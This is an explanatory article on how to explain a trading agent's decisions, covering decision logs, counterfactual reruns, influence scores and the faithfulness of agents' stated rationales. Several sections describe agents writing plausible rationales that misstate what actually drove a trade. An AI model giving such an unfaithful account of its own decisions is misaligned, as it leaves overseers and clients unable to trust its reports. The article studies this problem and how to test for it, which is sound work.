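# Explaining why an AI agent took a trade: decision logs, reruns, input influence and self-explanation

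## What people ask about an agent's trade, and what could answer them

A trading agent is a language model that reads market information, calls software tools, and proposes, approves or places orders. In late September 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood began offering such agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). A customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or as open-ended as a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. Brokerage firms are also beginning to explore agents, including ones that execute trades, according to Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for the brokerage regulator FINRA.

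People will eventually ask why an agent placed a particular order. When Robinhood (2026) first let customers connect their own agents in May, it promised that if a trade looked wrong, its support staff could review what the customer had asked the agent to do and what the agent then did. That leaves out how the agent got from the request to the trade. Professional investors have had the same problem with older kinds of trading model. CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade* (2026), a blog post for investment professionals, draws on a year of meetings in which fund managers had to explain why their model bought one specific stock. The weaker answers described the signals, the optimiser and the risk model, which can be an accurate account of how the system decides in general but doesn't explain the particular trade.

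### From prompt to order

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and puts out text. Ordinary software around it, usually called the harness, does the rest: it assembles what the model reads, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and passes orders along. Wu, Li and Huang (2026), in *Vibe-Trading*, a framework for building trading agents, write one step of this loop as

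$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the context, all the text the model receives at step $t$; $\pi$ is the model; and $a_t$ is the action, which might be a request for data, a calculation or an order. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from". The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of the text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The harness then adds the result of the action to the context, and the loop runs again.

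Some of the context stays fixed, such as the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and the rest arrives as the agent works. The prompt in *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of agents that trade with simulated money, requires the agent to gather evidence from tools before making a final decision. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for getting price quotes, viewing open positions with their cost, simulating an order to check for warnings, and placing the order.

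An agent's memory is also text. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so designers save some of what the agent wrote and paste it into the next prompt. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), each agent starts a trading period with the exact words it wrote in a memory field during the previous period. An opinion formed on Monday can therefore be an input on Tuesday. In long sessions, the framework of Wu and colleagues replaces older observations with short summaries as the context fills up. The full results stay in storage, but the model may have read only the summary when it made its decision.

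The model often writes out some reasoning before it acts. The *LiveMACE* prompt requires a short plan before each phase of execution and a stated purpose before each tool call. Other designs exclude such reasoning. The prompt in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a stock-market benchmark, requires "an executable trading decision, not an analytical report", as a single block of structured data with no text around it. An order from such a setup may come with no stated reason.

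In many designs, the model's output is only a proposal. TradeArena, the test platform in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), has a risk layer that can clip, block or annotate a decision before execution. Wu and colleagues add a gate that compares each order with the account holder's mandate before it reaches the broker. The mandate sets limits on instruments, order size, leverage and other aspects of trading, and supporting research cannot widen it. Checks like these can be ordinary code. If an agent requests 1,000 shares and a rule in the risk layer cuts the order to 600, the reason for the cut is in that rule and can't be found by studying the model.

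Either a person or another model may have to approve an agent's trade. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default for agents inside its app, but customers who connect an outside agent can let it trade without their confirmation. In *TradingAgents*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) modelled a trading firm in which approval comes from another agent. Analyst agents write reports, bullish and bearish researchers debate them, a trader agent makes a decision and writes its rationale, a risk team debates the plan, and a fund-manager agent approves it. Because the risk team reads the trader's rationale, that rationale can influence a later decision even if it misdescribes how the trader made the earlier one. "Why did the trader propose this?" and "why did the manager approve it?" may therefore have different answers.

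### Why nobody can read off the logic

A coded trading rule, by comparison, might be to buy 1,000 shares when the price closes above its 50-day average and at least one broker has upgraded the stock that week. Anyone with the code and the day's data can work out which conditions held and what the program would have done if one of them had failed.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing oversight of trading algorithms rests on three assumptions. The first is that someone has written down the logic where others can inspect it. The second is that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day. The third is that a validated version of the program will behave the same way on identical inputs until the firm changes it. They think language-model agents break all three.

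An agent's prompt is the closest thing it has to a written rule, but an instruction such as "approve orders that the evidence supports" doesn't specify how to weigh the evidence or how much is enough. Those weights and thresholds come from the model's parameters, a vast set of numbers that training adjusted together. None of these numbers is labelled "broker upgrades", and someone who printed the complete file would find no line that approved the order.

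Funds already trade on machine-learning models that people struggle to interpret. An agent takes more steps to reach an order, so a stale quote from an early tool call can matter more than anything in the final instruction. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that agents also generate rationales in natural language, whereas older models produced a forecast with no reasoning attached. The survey adds that making those rationales reflect what the system did requires structured decision logs and observations anchored in real data.

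### One order, three questions

In an invented example, an approval agent at a fund receives a proposed order to buy 1,000 shares in a company. It sees that a broker has upgraded the stock, a headline reports strong earnings, and the share price has been rising, which traders call momentum. The agent approves the order. The rationale in the decision log, the stored record of the decision, cites only the earnings.

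*Why did the agent approve this order?* Someone who asks this wants to know what caused the agent to approve the order rather than refuse it. The cause need not be any of the three market inputs. If the prompt had contained an instruction to approve every small order unless a warning appeared, the agent could have approved this one because there was no warning, and the upgrade, the earnings and the momentum could have had no effect. The person may also want a justification, which is different from a cause. The ideal answer in the CFA Institute post connects the signals behind a trade to economic logic, but a sound economic case for buying after good earnings would be just as sound if the earnings had not influenced the agent.

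*Which input influenced the decision most?* To answer this, somebody has to choose a list of inputs and then rank them. The headline could count as one item or as a dozen words, and the standing instructions could be included or left out. Even a correct ranking may not show whether the decision depended on the top input. Earnings could rank first even if the agent would have approved the trade without them, because the upgrade and the momentum were enough. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) regard the ranking question as well posed for a model that makes a single prediction. For an agent, they write, the matching question is why it took this action now, given its alternatives and the memory, evidence and tools available at that moment.

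*Would the agent approve the order again under a changed prompt?* Answering this requires a prediction, such as whether the agent would still approve the order if the fund added a line telling it to disregard broker opinions. Because the model samples its output from a probability distribution, the answer should be a rate of approval over many runs, and a plain yes or no will often mislead. Someone could estimate that rate by running the new prompt repeatedly, without knowing why the agent approves anything. Knowing what caused the original approval does not settle what the agent would do under a reworded prompt, since the new words may change how the model treats every input.

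People can easily mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. Learning that earnings ranked first does not establish that earnings caused the approval, or that the agent will refuse the next order that follows poor earnings, but a client may conclude both.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The rationale in the log sounds reasonable, since good earnings are a respectable reason to buy a stock, but earnings may not have driven this approval. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary for this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For a trade, the working test of faithfulness is whether the explanation names what drove the decision. If the upgrade drove the approval, the earnings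 rationale is plausible but unfaithful. If the earnings drove it, the same rationale is faithful, and rereading it can't show which case is true.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) makes the idea measurable as the difference between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. The rationale in the example implies that only earnings influenced the trade. If the upgrade also influenced it, the rationale fails by omission, even though every word in it may be correct.

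"Faithful" has another meaning in research on language models, and the two get confused. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the decision process from faithfulness to the input, which means that the output agrees with the material the user supplied. A rationale that reports the earnings headline accurately is faithful to the input, but it can still misstate what mattered to the decision.

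Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An experienced trader who finds the earnings rationale convincing has judged only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and believes a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. A compliance officer who signs off on the logged rationale is in a similar position, usually with less at stake.

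Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a strict yes-or-no standard for faithfulness. Any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. Measuring faithfulness is still a problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly. Each test therefore relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

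### Reasons written before and after the decision

A rationale is the reason the agent states for its decision, whenever it states it. A post-hoc explanation is any account of the decision produced afterward, by the agent or anyone else. If an agent explains yesterday's trade this morning, its explanation is both a rationale and post hoc. An analyst's chart of which signals contributed to the trade is only a post-hoc explanation, because it didn't come from the agent.

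A language model writes its output in sequence, and what it has already written affects what comes next. The approval agent's stated reason can therefore influence its verdict only if the output format puts the reason first. A reviewer should check the order of the two fields before giving the reason any weight.

A rationale written before the verdict can still be unfaithful. When the model writes its verdict, the broker upgrade is still in the context alongside the sentence about earnings, and it can influence the verdict directly. The upgrade may also have shaped that sentence. A model already inclined to approve because of the upgrade could cite earnings as the most respectable argument for approving, and the log would look the same as if earnings had decided the matter. Chaduvula and colleagues describe reasoning traces as self-reported and liable to diverge from the real causes of behaviour,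 especially when tool results, memory updates or retrieved documents dominate the later steps. Ren and colleagues treat the agent's reasoning as a claim to test.

### The available kinds of evidence

Theory can establish which of the three questions a given observation can answer. A decision log records the model's inputs and outputs. Reruns show how often the agent makes the same decision, and experiments on the inputs show how the decision changes when one input is changed or removed. An investigator can compare the agent's own account with what it does. Investigators with access to the model's internals can also measure the numerical activity behind an output. Studies of people show what reviewers and clients do with an explanation.

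## What counterfactuals and influence scores can establish in principle

### The but-for test

One way to find out whether the broker's upgrade caused the approval agent to approve the order is to ask whether the agent would have approved it without the upgrade. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation* (2018) traces the idea to Hume and Mill, and credits the philosopher David Lewis with formalising it.

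Under Lewis's account in *Counterfactuals* (1973), the statement "If the broker had not upgraded the stock, the agent would have refused the order" is true if the agent refuses in the possible worlds that have no upgrade but otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. Nobody can go back and treat a patient differently, but an investigator studying an agent can get much nearer to the alternative world by deleting the upgrade from the recorded inputs and running the model again.

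The but-for test can miss causes when more than one input was enough on its own to produce the decision. Suppose for now that the agent follows a fixed rule and approves whenever it sees either an upgrade or strong earnings. This order had both. Removing either one alone would not have changed the approval, so by the but-for test neither caused it, yet the agent would have refused if both had been missing. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is probably common in trading, since strong earnings often prompt upgrades.

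Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl refined the test in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Roughly, their version lets the investigator change some of the surrounding facts before checking whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. Without the upgrade, the approval depends on the earnings, so the earnings count as a cause. The upgrade counts as a cause for the same reason. Their definition limits which facts the investigator may change, because otherwise far too many things would count as causes. Momentum still doesn't count as a cause, because under the rule the approval doesn't depend on it for any combination of the other two inputs.

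From the same facts, a reviewer could therefore report that neither the upgrade nor the earnings caused the approval, or that both did. The but-for answer is useful to someone who wants to know whether deleting one input would have stopped the trade, but someone who wants to know what the agent was responding to needs the Halpern-Pearl answer.

### The nearest input that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned Lewis's closest world into a kind of explanation. A bank might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns something they can act on without having to understand the model. To find such an explanation, a computer searches for the input nearest to the original that produces a different decision:

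$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i,x').$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, $x'$ is a candidate replacement, $f_w$ is the model with its parameters $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the output the search aims for. The squared term penalises candidates whose output is far from $y'$, and the distance $d$ penalises candidates far from $x_i$. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. For inputs that can take only a limited set of values, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, express the same idea more directly, as the smallest distance $d(z,z')$ between the original input $z$ and any input $z'$ that gives the other decision.

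To apply this to the approval agent, drop the fixed rule and suppose that the fund has run the agent a very large number of times on the same order, showing it different combinations of the three inputs. These invented approval rates will serve for the rest of the section:

| Inputs shown | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Upgrade | 0.80 |
| Earnings | 0.80 |
| Momentum | 0.20 |
| Upgrade and earnings | 0.90 |
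| Upgrade and momentum | 0.85 |
| Earnings and momentum | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.90 |

We count the decision as reversed when the rate falls below one half, and measure distance by the number of inputs deleted. Deleting any one input leaves the rate at 0.85 or above. Of the three possible pairs, only deleting the upgrade and the earnings reverses the decision, lowering the rate to 0.20. So the nearest counterfactual is "the agent would probably have refused if there had been neither an upgrade nor strong earnings". Halpern and Pearl's definition gave the same pair under the fixed rule.

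That answer depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would bring each student's prediction to the overall average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, an ordinary squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a narrow range, so even relatively large changes in them added little to the distance. When they rescaled each variable by its spread, the same student's result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. They recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical variation in that variable, partly because this distance tends to alter only a few variables.

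Choosing a distance measure is harder for text, because distance could be measured in facts, words or characters, and each might lead to a different nearest input. The result may also depend on whether replacements are allowed as well as deletions, since replacing the strong earnings with a profit warning might reverse the decision in one step. Wachter and colleagues note that changes too small for people to see can flip an image classifier's output, apparently because the altered picture is no longer quite like a real image. Similarly, the nearest input that reverses an agent's decision could be text that no news feed would supply.

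A nearest counterfactual also can't show that the inputs it leaves unchanged had no influence. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not, although the same network scored both groups and race affected its predictions. Similarly, if the nearest counterfactual for a trade leaves momentum unchanged, momentum may still have made a difference.

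### Two influence scores that disagree

People who ask which input mattered most want a ranking, and an influence score supplies one. Write $v(S)$ for the approval rate when the agent sees only the inputs in the set $S$, and $N$ for the full set of inputs. The leave-one-out score for input $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The leave-one-out score is $0.90-0.85=0.05$ for the upgrade, $0.90-0.85=0.05$ for the earnings, and $0.90-0.90=0$ for momentum. Leave-one-out is the but-for test applied to rates, so it has the same difficulty with overlapping evidence. The three scores add up to 0.10, although showing the agent all three inputs raises its approval rate by 0.80.

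The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Start with no inputs, add them one at a time, and record how much each addition raises the approval rate. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

| Order of adding | Upgrade | Earnings | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade, earnings, momentum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
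| Upgrade, momentum, earnings | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Earnings, upgrade, momentum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Earnings, momentum, upgrade | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Momentum, upgrade, earnings | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Momentum, earnings, upgrade | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.375** | **0.375** | **0.05** |

In the top row, for example, the upgrade takes the rate from 0.10 to 0.80, the earnings take it from 0.80 to 0.90, and momentum leaves it there. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs come before $i$:

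$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when it contains one. For the upgrade, that gives

$$\phi_U=\tfrac13(0.70)+\tfrac16(0.10)+\tfrac16(0.65)+\tfrac13(0.05)=0.375.$$

The table also shows why the two scores disagree. Whichever of the upgrade and the earnings comes earlier adds at least 0.65, and whichever comes later adds at most 0.10, because the earlier one has already produced most of the increase. Leave-one-out measures only what an input adds when it comes last. Shapley also averages in the cases where it comes before the other, so the two inputs share the credit. A client who reads "0.05" will think that the earnings hardly mattered, and a client who reads "0.375" may think that approval would have been in serious doubt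 without them. The second client would be wrong, since the agent would still have approved 85% of the time.

Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, list the four axioms that single out the Shapley value as the only possible division:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the total. Here $0.375+0.375+0.05=0.80$, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.
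- *Symmetry*: inputs that make the same contribution to every combination get the same score, as the upgrade and the earnings do.
- *Dummy player*: an input that never adds anything gets zero. Momentum does not qualify, because it adds something when it arrives early.
- *Additivity*: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores. A fund with two approval agents could add their scores to explain the expected number of approvals.

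These rules for dividing credit are reasonable, but none requires that an input get a high score if removing it would change the decision.

Pei and colleagues instead use the formula to help set the weights of three specialist agents in a system that trades cryptocurrencies. The agents read price data, blockchain activity, and economic news and sentiment. The system scores every agent, pair and trio by the past performance of the portfolio each proposed, and calculates Shapley values from those scores. An agent gets a high Shapley value by being associated with good returns. To learn which headline led to yesterday's purchase, someone would still need the approval rates, or something like them, for that purchase.

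### What the scores leave open

Removing an input requires deciding what the agent will see in its place. An investigator could delete the earnings line, write "earnings in line with expectations", or substitute a poor result. Suppose the agent approves the trade at a rate of 0.90 with all inputs present. With the upgrade and momentum still showing, the rate is 0.85 when the earnings line is missing and 0.40 when it reports poor earnings. The leave-one-out score for earnings is then 0.05 or 0.50, depending on the replacement. Shapley values depend on the same choice at every step, and their total also changes because it is measured from the approval rate when every input has been replaced. Even deleting the line may give the agent information if it expects to find earnings there. An influence score is hard to interpret without a statement of what replaced the input.

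Even with the replacement settled, agents with identical Shapley values can respond differently when an input is deleted. A second agent might start from an approval rate of 0.10 and simply add up its inputs, with the upgrade always adding 0.375, the earnings 0.375, and momentum 0.05. Its Shapley values would match the original agent's. But deleting the earnings would lower its approval rate from 0.90 to 0.525, while the original agent's rate drops only to 0.85.

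*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this sort of ambiguity is general. Its theorem covers any scoring method that satisfies completeness and linearity. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its average output on a baseline. *Linearity* here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Both properties hold for SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input.

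The proof works by construction. Choose any behaviour near the actual input, such as approval becoming more likely as the earnings surprise grows, and choose any score. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model with both that behaviour and that score. It also contains a model with the opposite behaviour and the same score, because the method takes into account how the model behaves far away at the baseline, and the model can bend there as needed. Someone who sees only the score and has to choose between the two behaviours then faces

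$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between the two than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 on each.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input could do better on tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as poorly. Even for a family of very simple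 one-variable curves, a complete and linear score had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it doesn't apply to the approval table, where each input is either shown or hidden and all eight rates are known. Real earnings figures do vary in this way, so a positive Shapley value for a 6% earnings surprise doesn't establish that a 7% surprise would have made approval more likely. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly on that. For a client who wants to know whether the order would have passed without the earnings, the 0.85 in the table is a better answer than any score computed from the table.

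### One approved order under a changed prompt

The numbers so far describe many runs, but people usually ask about a single decision. Suppose the fund rewords the agent's prompt, the approval rate for this order falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the fund knows both rates exactly. The agent approved the order under the old prompt. What is the chance that it would have approved the order under the new one?

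The answer is 0.6 if the random draw in the original run had no bearing on what the agent would have done under the new prompt. But the draw that led the agent to approve the order might also have favoured approval under the new wording.

Picture 1,000 equally likely random draws. Under the old prompt 900 of them lead to approval, and under the new prompt 600 do. At most, all 600 of the new approvals are among the old 900. At the other extreme, the 100 draws that led to refusal under the old prompt all lead to approval under the new one, which leaves 500 of the new approvals among the old 900. Given that the order passed the first time, the chance that it would still pass is therefore between $500/900=0.556$ and $600/900=0.667$. In general, with an old rate $p$ and a new rate $q$,

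$$\frac{\max(0,\;p+q-1)}{p}\;\le\;P(\text{new prompt approves}\mid\text{old prompt approved})\;\le\;\frac{\min(p,q)}{p}.$$

More reruns cannot narrow this range. Each run uses only one prompt, so reruns can show how often each verdict occurs under each prompt, but not which verdicts the two prompts would produce on the same random draw.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived bounds of this kind for the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. It is a probabilistic version of the but-for test. For the reworded prompt, this probability lies between 0.333 and 0.444, found by subtracting the range above from one. They show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can tighten them without further assumptions. The version used here requires that nothing else influence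 both the choice of prompt and the verdict, which the fund can arrange by assigning the prompts itself.

The bounds can still settle some disputes. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility because it guarantees that the cause was more likely than not necessary. For this order, even the upper bound of 0.444 is below one half, so the old wording was probably not necessary for the approval, whatever the hidden pairing of verdicts. The broker upgrade moves the rate from 0.85 to 0.90, and the same calculation gives a probability between 0.056 and 0.167 that it was necessary.

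The width of the range depends heavily on how consistent the agent was under the old prompt. If it had approved the order 99% of the time under the old prompt and 60% under the new one, the chance of the order still passing would be between 0.596 and 0.606, which is nearly a single value. If the approval rate is 50% under both prompts, the range runs from 0 to 1, because the rates would be the same whether the rewording changed no decisions or reversed all of them.

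*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of a system's causal structure can also tighten the bounds. Suppose the fund had kept the old prompt and added a second check that can veto an approval but never grant one. Every order that passes the new procedure must have passed the old one, so a drop to 0.6 would give exactly 0.667. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) provides formulas for more than two outcomes, which are needed for agents that choose among buying, holding and selling.

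### Models that share the random draw

Replacing the range with one number requires specifying how the agent's decision depends on the random draw. Say the software draws a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1, and under the old prompt the agent approves when $u$ is below 0.9. Under the new prompt it could approve when $u$ is below 0.6, and then two thirds of the old approvals survive. Or it could approve when $u$ is above 0.4. Then only draws between 0.4 and 0.9 lead to approval under both prompts, and the share of old approvals that survive is 0.556. Both designs give an approval rate of 0.9 under the old prompt and 0.6 under the new one.

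Researchers often use a design known as the Gumbel-max model. For each possible output $j$ with probability $p_j$, it draws an independent random number $g_j$ from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects

$$\arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j+g_j\}.$$

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To get a counterfactual, the model keeps the $g_j$ fixed and changes the $p_j$. With only two outputs, the agent approves when

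$$g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{approve}}<\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is $\log 9\approx 2.20$ under the old prompt and $\log 1.5\approx 0.41$ under the new one. Any draw below 0.41 is also below 2.20, so every trade approved under the new prompt would also have been approved under the old one. The answer is therefore $0.6/0.9\approx 0.667$, the top of the range.

The model relies on monotonicity, which here means that a rewording that lowers the approval rate never turns a refusal into an approval. Oberst and Sontag prove that their Gumbel-max model implies monotonicity whenever there are two outcomes, and they state that the choice of model cannot be tested with data. It is far from obvious that monotonicity holds for prompts. For example, a line telling the agent to disregard broker opinions might lower approvals overall but still lead to approval in an occasional run where the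 agent would otherwise have refused because it distrusted the upgrade.

With more than two outcomes, different samplers can disagree completely about what would have happened in a single case. Oberst and Sontag describe two samplers with identical probabilities and the same observed outcome, where one implies that a different action would have led to outcome 3 and the other implies outcome 4. The first implication is odd, because the different action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the observed outcome's probability unchanged. Gumbel-max models rule out such cases through a property called counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to switch only to an alternative whose probability has risen relative to that of the observed one. The rule is appealing, but Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that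 others have argued its suitability depends on the application.

Language models suit this approach because they choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from text a model has written, work out which random draws could have produced it, and feed those draws into an altered version of the model. In one test, they edited a model with the aim of making it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then generated counterfactuals for 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% named Rome and 45% still named Paris, and other details often changed too. The researchers say that their choice of Gumbel noise rests on precedent in the study of decision-making, and they acknowledge that experiments on a model cannot identify its counterfactuals.

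Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator as the model writes, and reuse it when regenerating text. Saving only the starting seed isn't enough, because the regenerated part begins at a different point in the sequence of random numbers. They had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then asked how it would have gone if her name had been Maeve. Apart from the name, the new story matched the original for two sentences, the first supplied by the researchers, and diverged early in the third. Lyra loses everything, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love, so a seemingly irrelevant change can alter the result even when the random numbers are the same.

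To use Chatzi and colleagues' method, a fund would need to control the sampler and to have saved its state before anyone asked about the trade. Ravfogel and colleagues' method can start from saved text, but it needs the model's token probabilities. With either method, an agent that reasons for several paragraphs makes thousands of draws before its verdict, so sharing those draws no longer guarantees monotonicity for the verdict. The result could fall anywhere from 0.556 to 0.667.

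A further difficulty for agents is that the same token can stand for different actions in different prompts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. A method that shares random draws between the two scenes token by token makes "2" more likely, so it predicts recklessness from an agent that has just been cautious. The same error would occur with an approval agent if the new prompt listed "refuse" where the old one had listed "approve".

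They describe each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, carry that meaning over to the new situation, and find actions that fit it. They tested this on 250 short biographies by altering a model so that it wrote about women instead of men, and checking whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-based one. The method needs only samples from the model, so it would work with a commercial model whose internals are closed. But someone still has to choose the categories, and sorting actions into "approve" and "refuse" does not show how the verdicts in the original and new situations are paired on a single draw.

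### Keeping or regenerating the later reasoning

An agent takes many steps between reading an input and giving its verdict. Suppose that after seeing the upgrade, the approval agent looked up the broker's target price and wrote a note saying that analysts were becoming more positive. An investigator who deletes the upgrade has to decide what to do with the target price and the note.

If the investigator leaves them in place and regenerates only the verdict, the change in the approval rate is the *direct effect* of the upgrade. If the agent makes its tool calls and writes its notes afresh, the change is the *total effect*. Write $x$ for the original inputs, $x'$ for the inputs without the upgrade, and $m$ for the recorded notes and tool results. Then

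$$\text{direct effect}=v(x,m)-v(x',m),\qquad \text{total effect}=v(x)-v(x'),$$

where $v(x,m)$ is the approval rate with the recorded material held fixed, and $v(x)$ is the rate when the agent produces that material anew.

Suppose the table of approval rates came from complete runs. The total effect of the upgrade, with the other two inputs present, is then 0.05. With the original notes fixed, the agent might approve 98% of the time with or without the upgrade, because the notes already contain the case for buying, and the direct effect would be zero. Someone who ran only that test could conclude that the upgrade was irrelevant, even though it had affected the decision earlier by shaping the notes.

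Conversely, the total effect could be close to zero even though the agent relies on the upgrade whenever it knows about it. If the upgrade is removed from its inputs, the agent might search the news and find it there.

Chatzi and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of sex on income in census records that they had a language model invent. Each record listed a person's sex early on, then attributes such as marital status and occupation, then income. To measure the direct effect, they changed the person's sex, kept everything else that came before income, and had the model regenerate the record from income onward. To measure the total effect, they changed the person's sex and let the model regenerate everything after it. In both tests, most incomes stayed the same or moved in the expected direction, down for men who became women and up for women who became men, but the total effect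 varied more from person to person. These effects were not apparent in the original records, where men and women had the same median income.

When the notes are held fixed, they may mention an upgrade that is no longer among the inputs. The agent would rarely see such a context in practice, and it may react to the inconsistency. The total effect avoids this problem and is usually what a client means by "would it have approved the order without the upgrade?" The direct effect is more useful for finding out whether the agent consulted the upgrade again when it gave its verdict or relied on what it had already written.

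## What decision logs can and cannot establish

Calculating the approval rates above required a known list of inputs. For a real order, an investigator has to get that list from the decision log, and no formula can make up for inputs missing from the log.

### A complete record of one order

Ren and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey of trading-agent research, set out a full record using an invented trade in Nvidia shares. On Day 1 a doctored headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's news feed, and the agent saves a note that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 prompts a review. The record of the Day 5 order has these fields:

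| Field | Contents | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | The headline, its feed and arrival date; Nvidia prices up to Day 5 | The firm's systems, and in part outside sources |
| Retrieved memory | The saved note, dated Day 1 and linked to the headline | The firm's systems |
| Model version and settings | The model, prompt template and sampling settings in force on Day 5 | The firm's systems |
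| Rationale and confidence | "Upgrade signals upside"; 90% | The agent |
| Intent and authorisation | An intent to buy 1,000 shares, a check against a 3,000-share limit, and the desk head's approval | The firm's systems |
| Fill | 800 of the 1,000 shares | The broker's confirmation |
| Replay | The same action in most reruns on identical inputs | A repeat test |

Only the rationale and the confidence figure depend on the agent's own account, provided that ordinary software writes the other fields and the agent can't edit them. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed it is. Software can establish that the agent wrote the saved note on Day 1 and received it back on Day 5, but the note's content is still the agent's opinion, in this example based on a fake headline.

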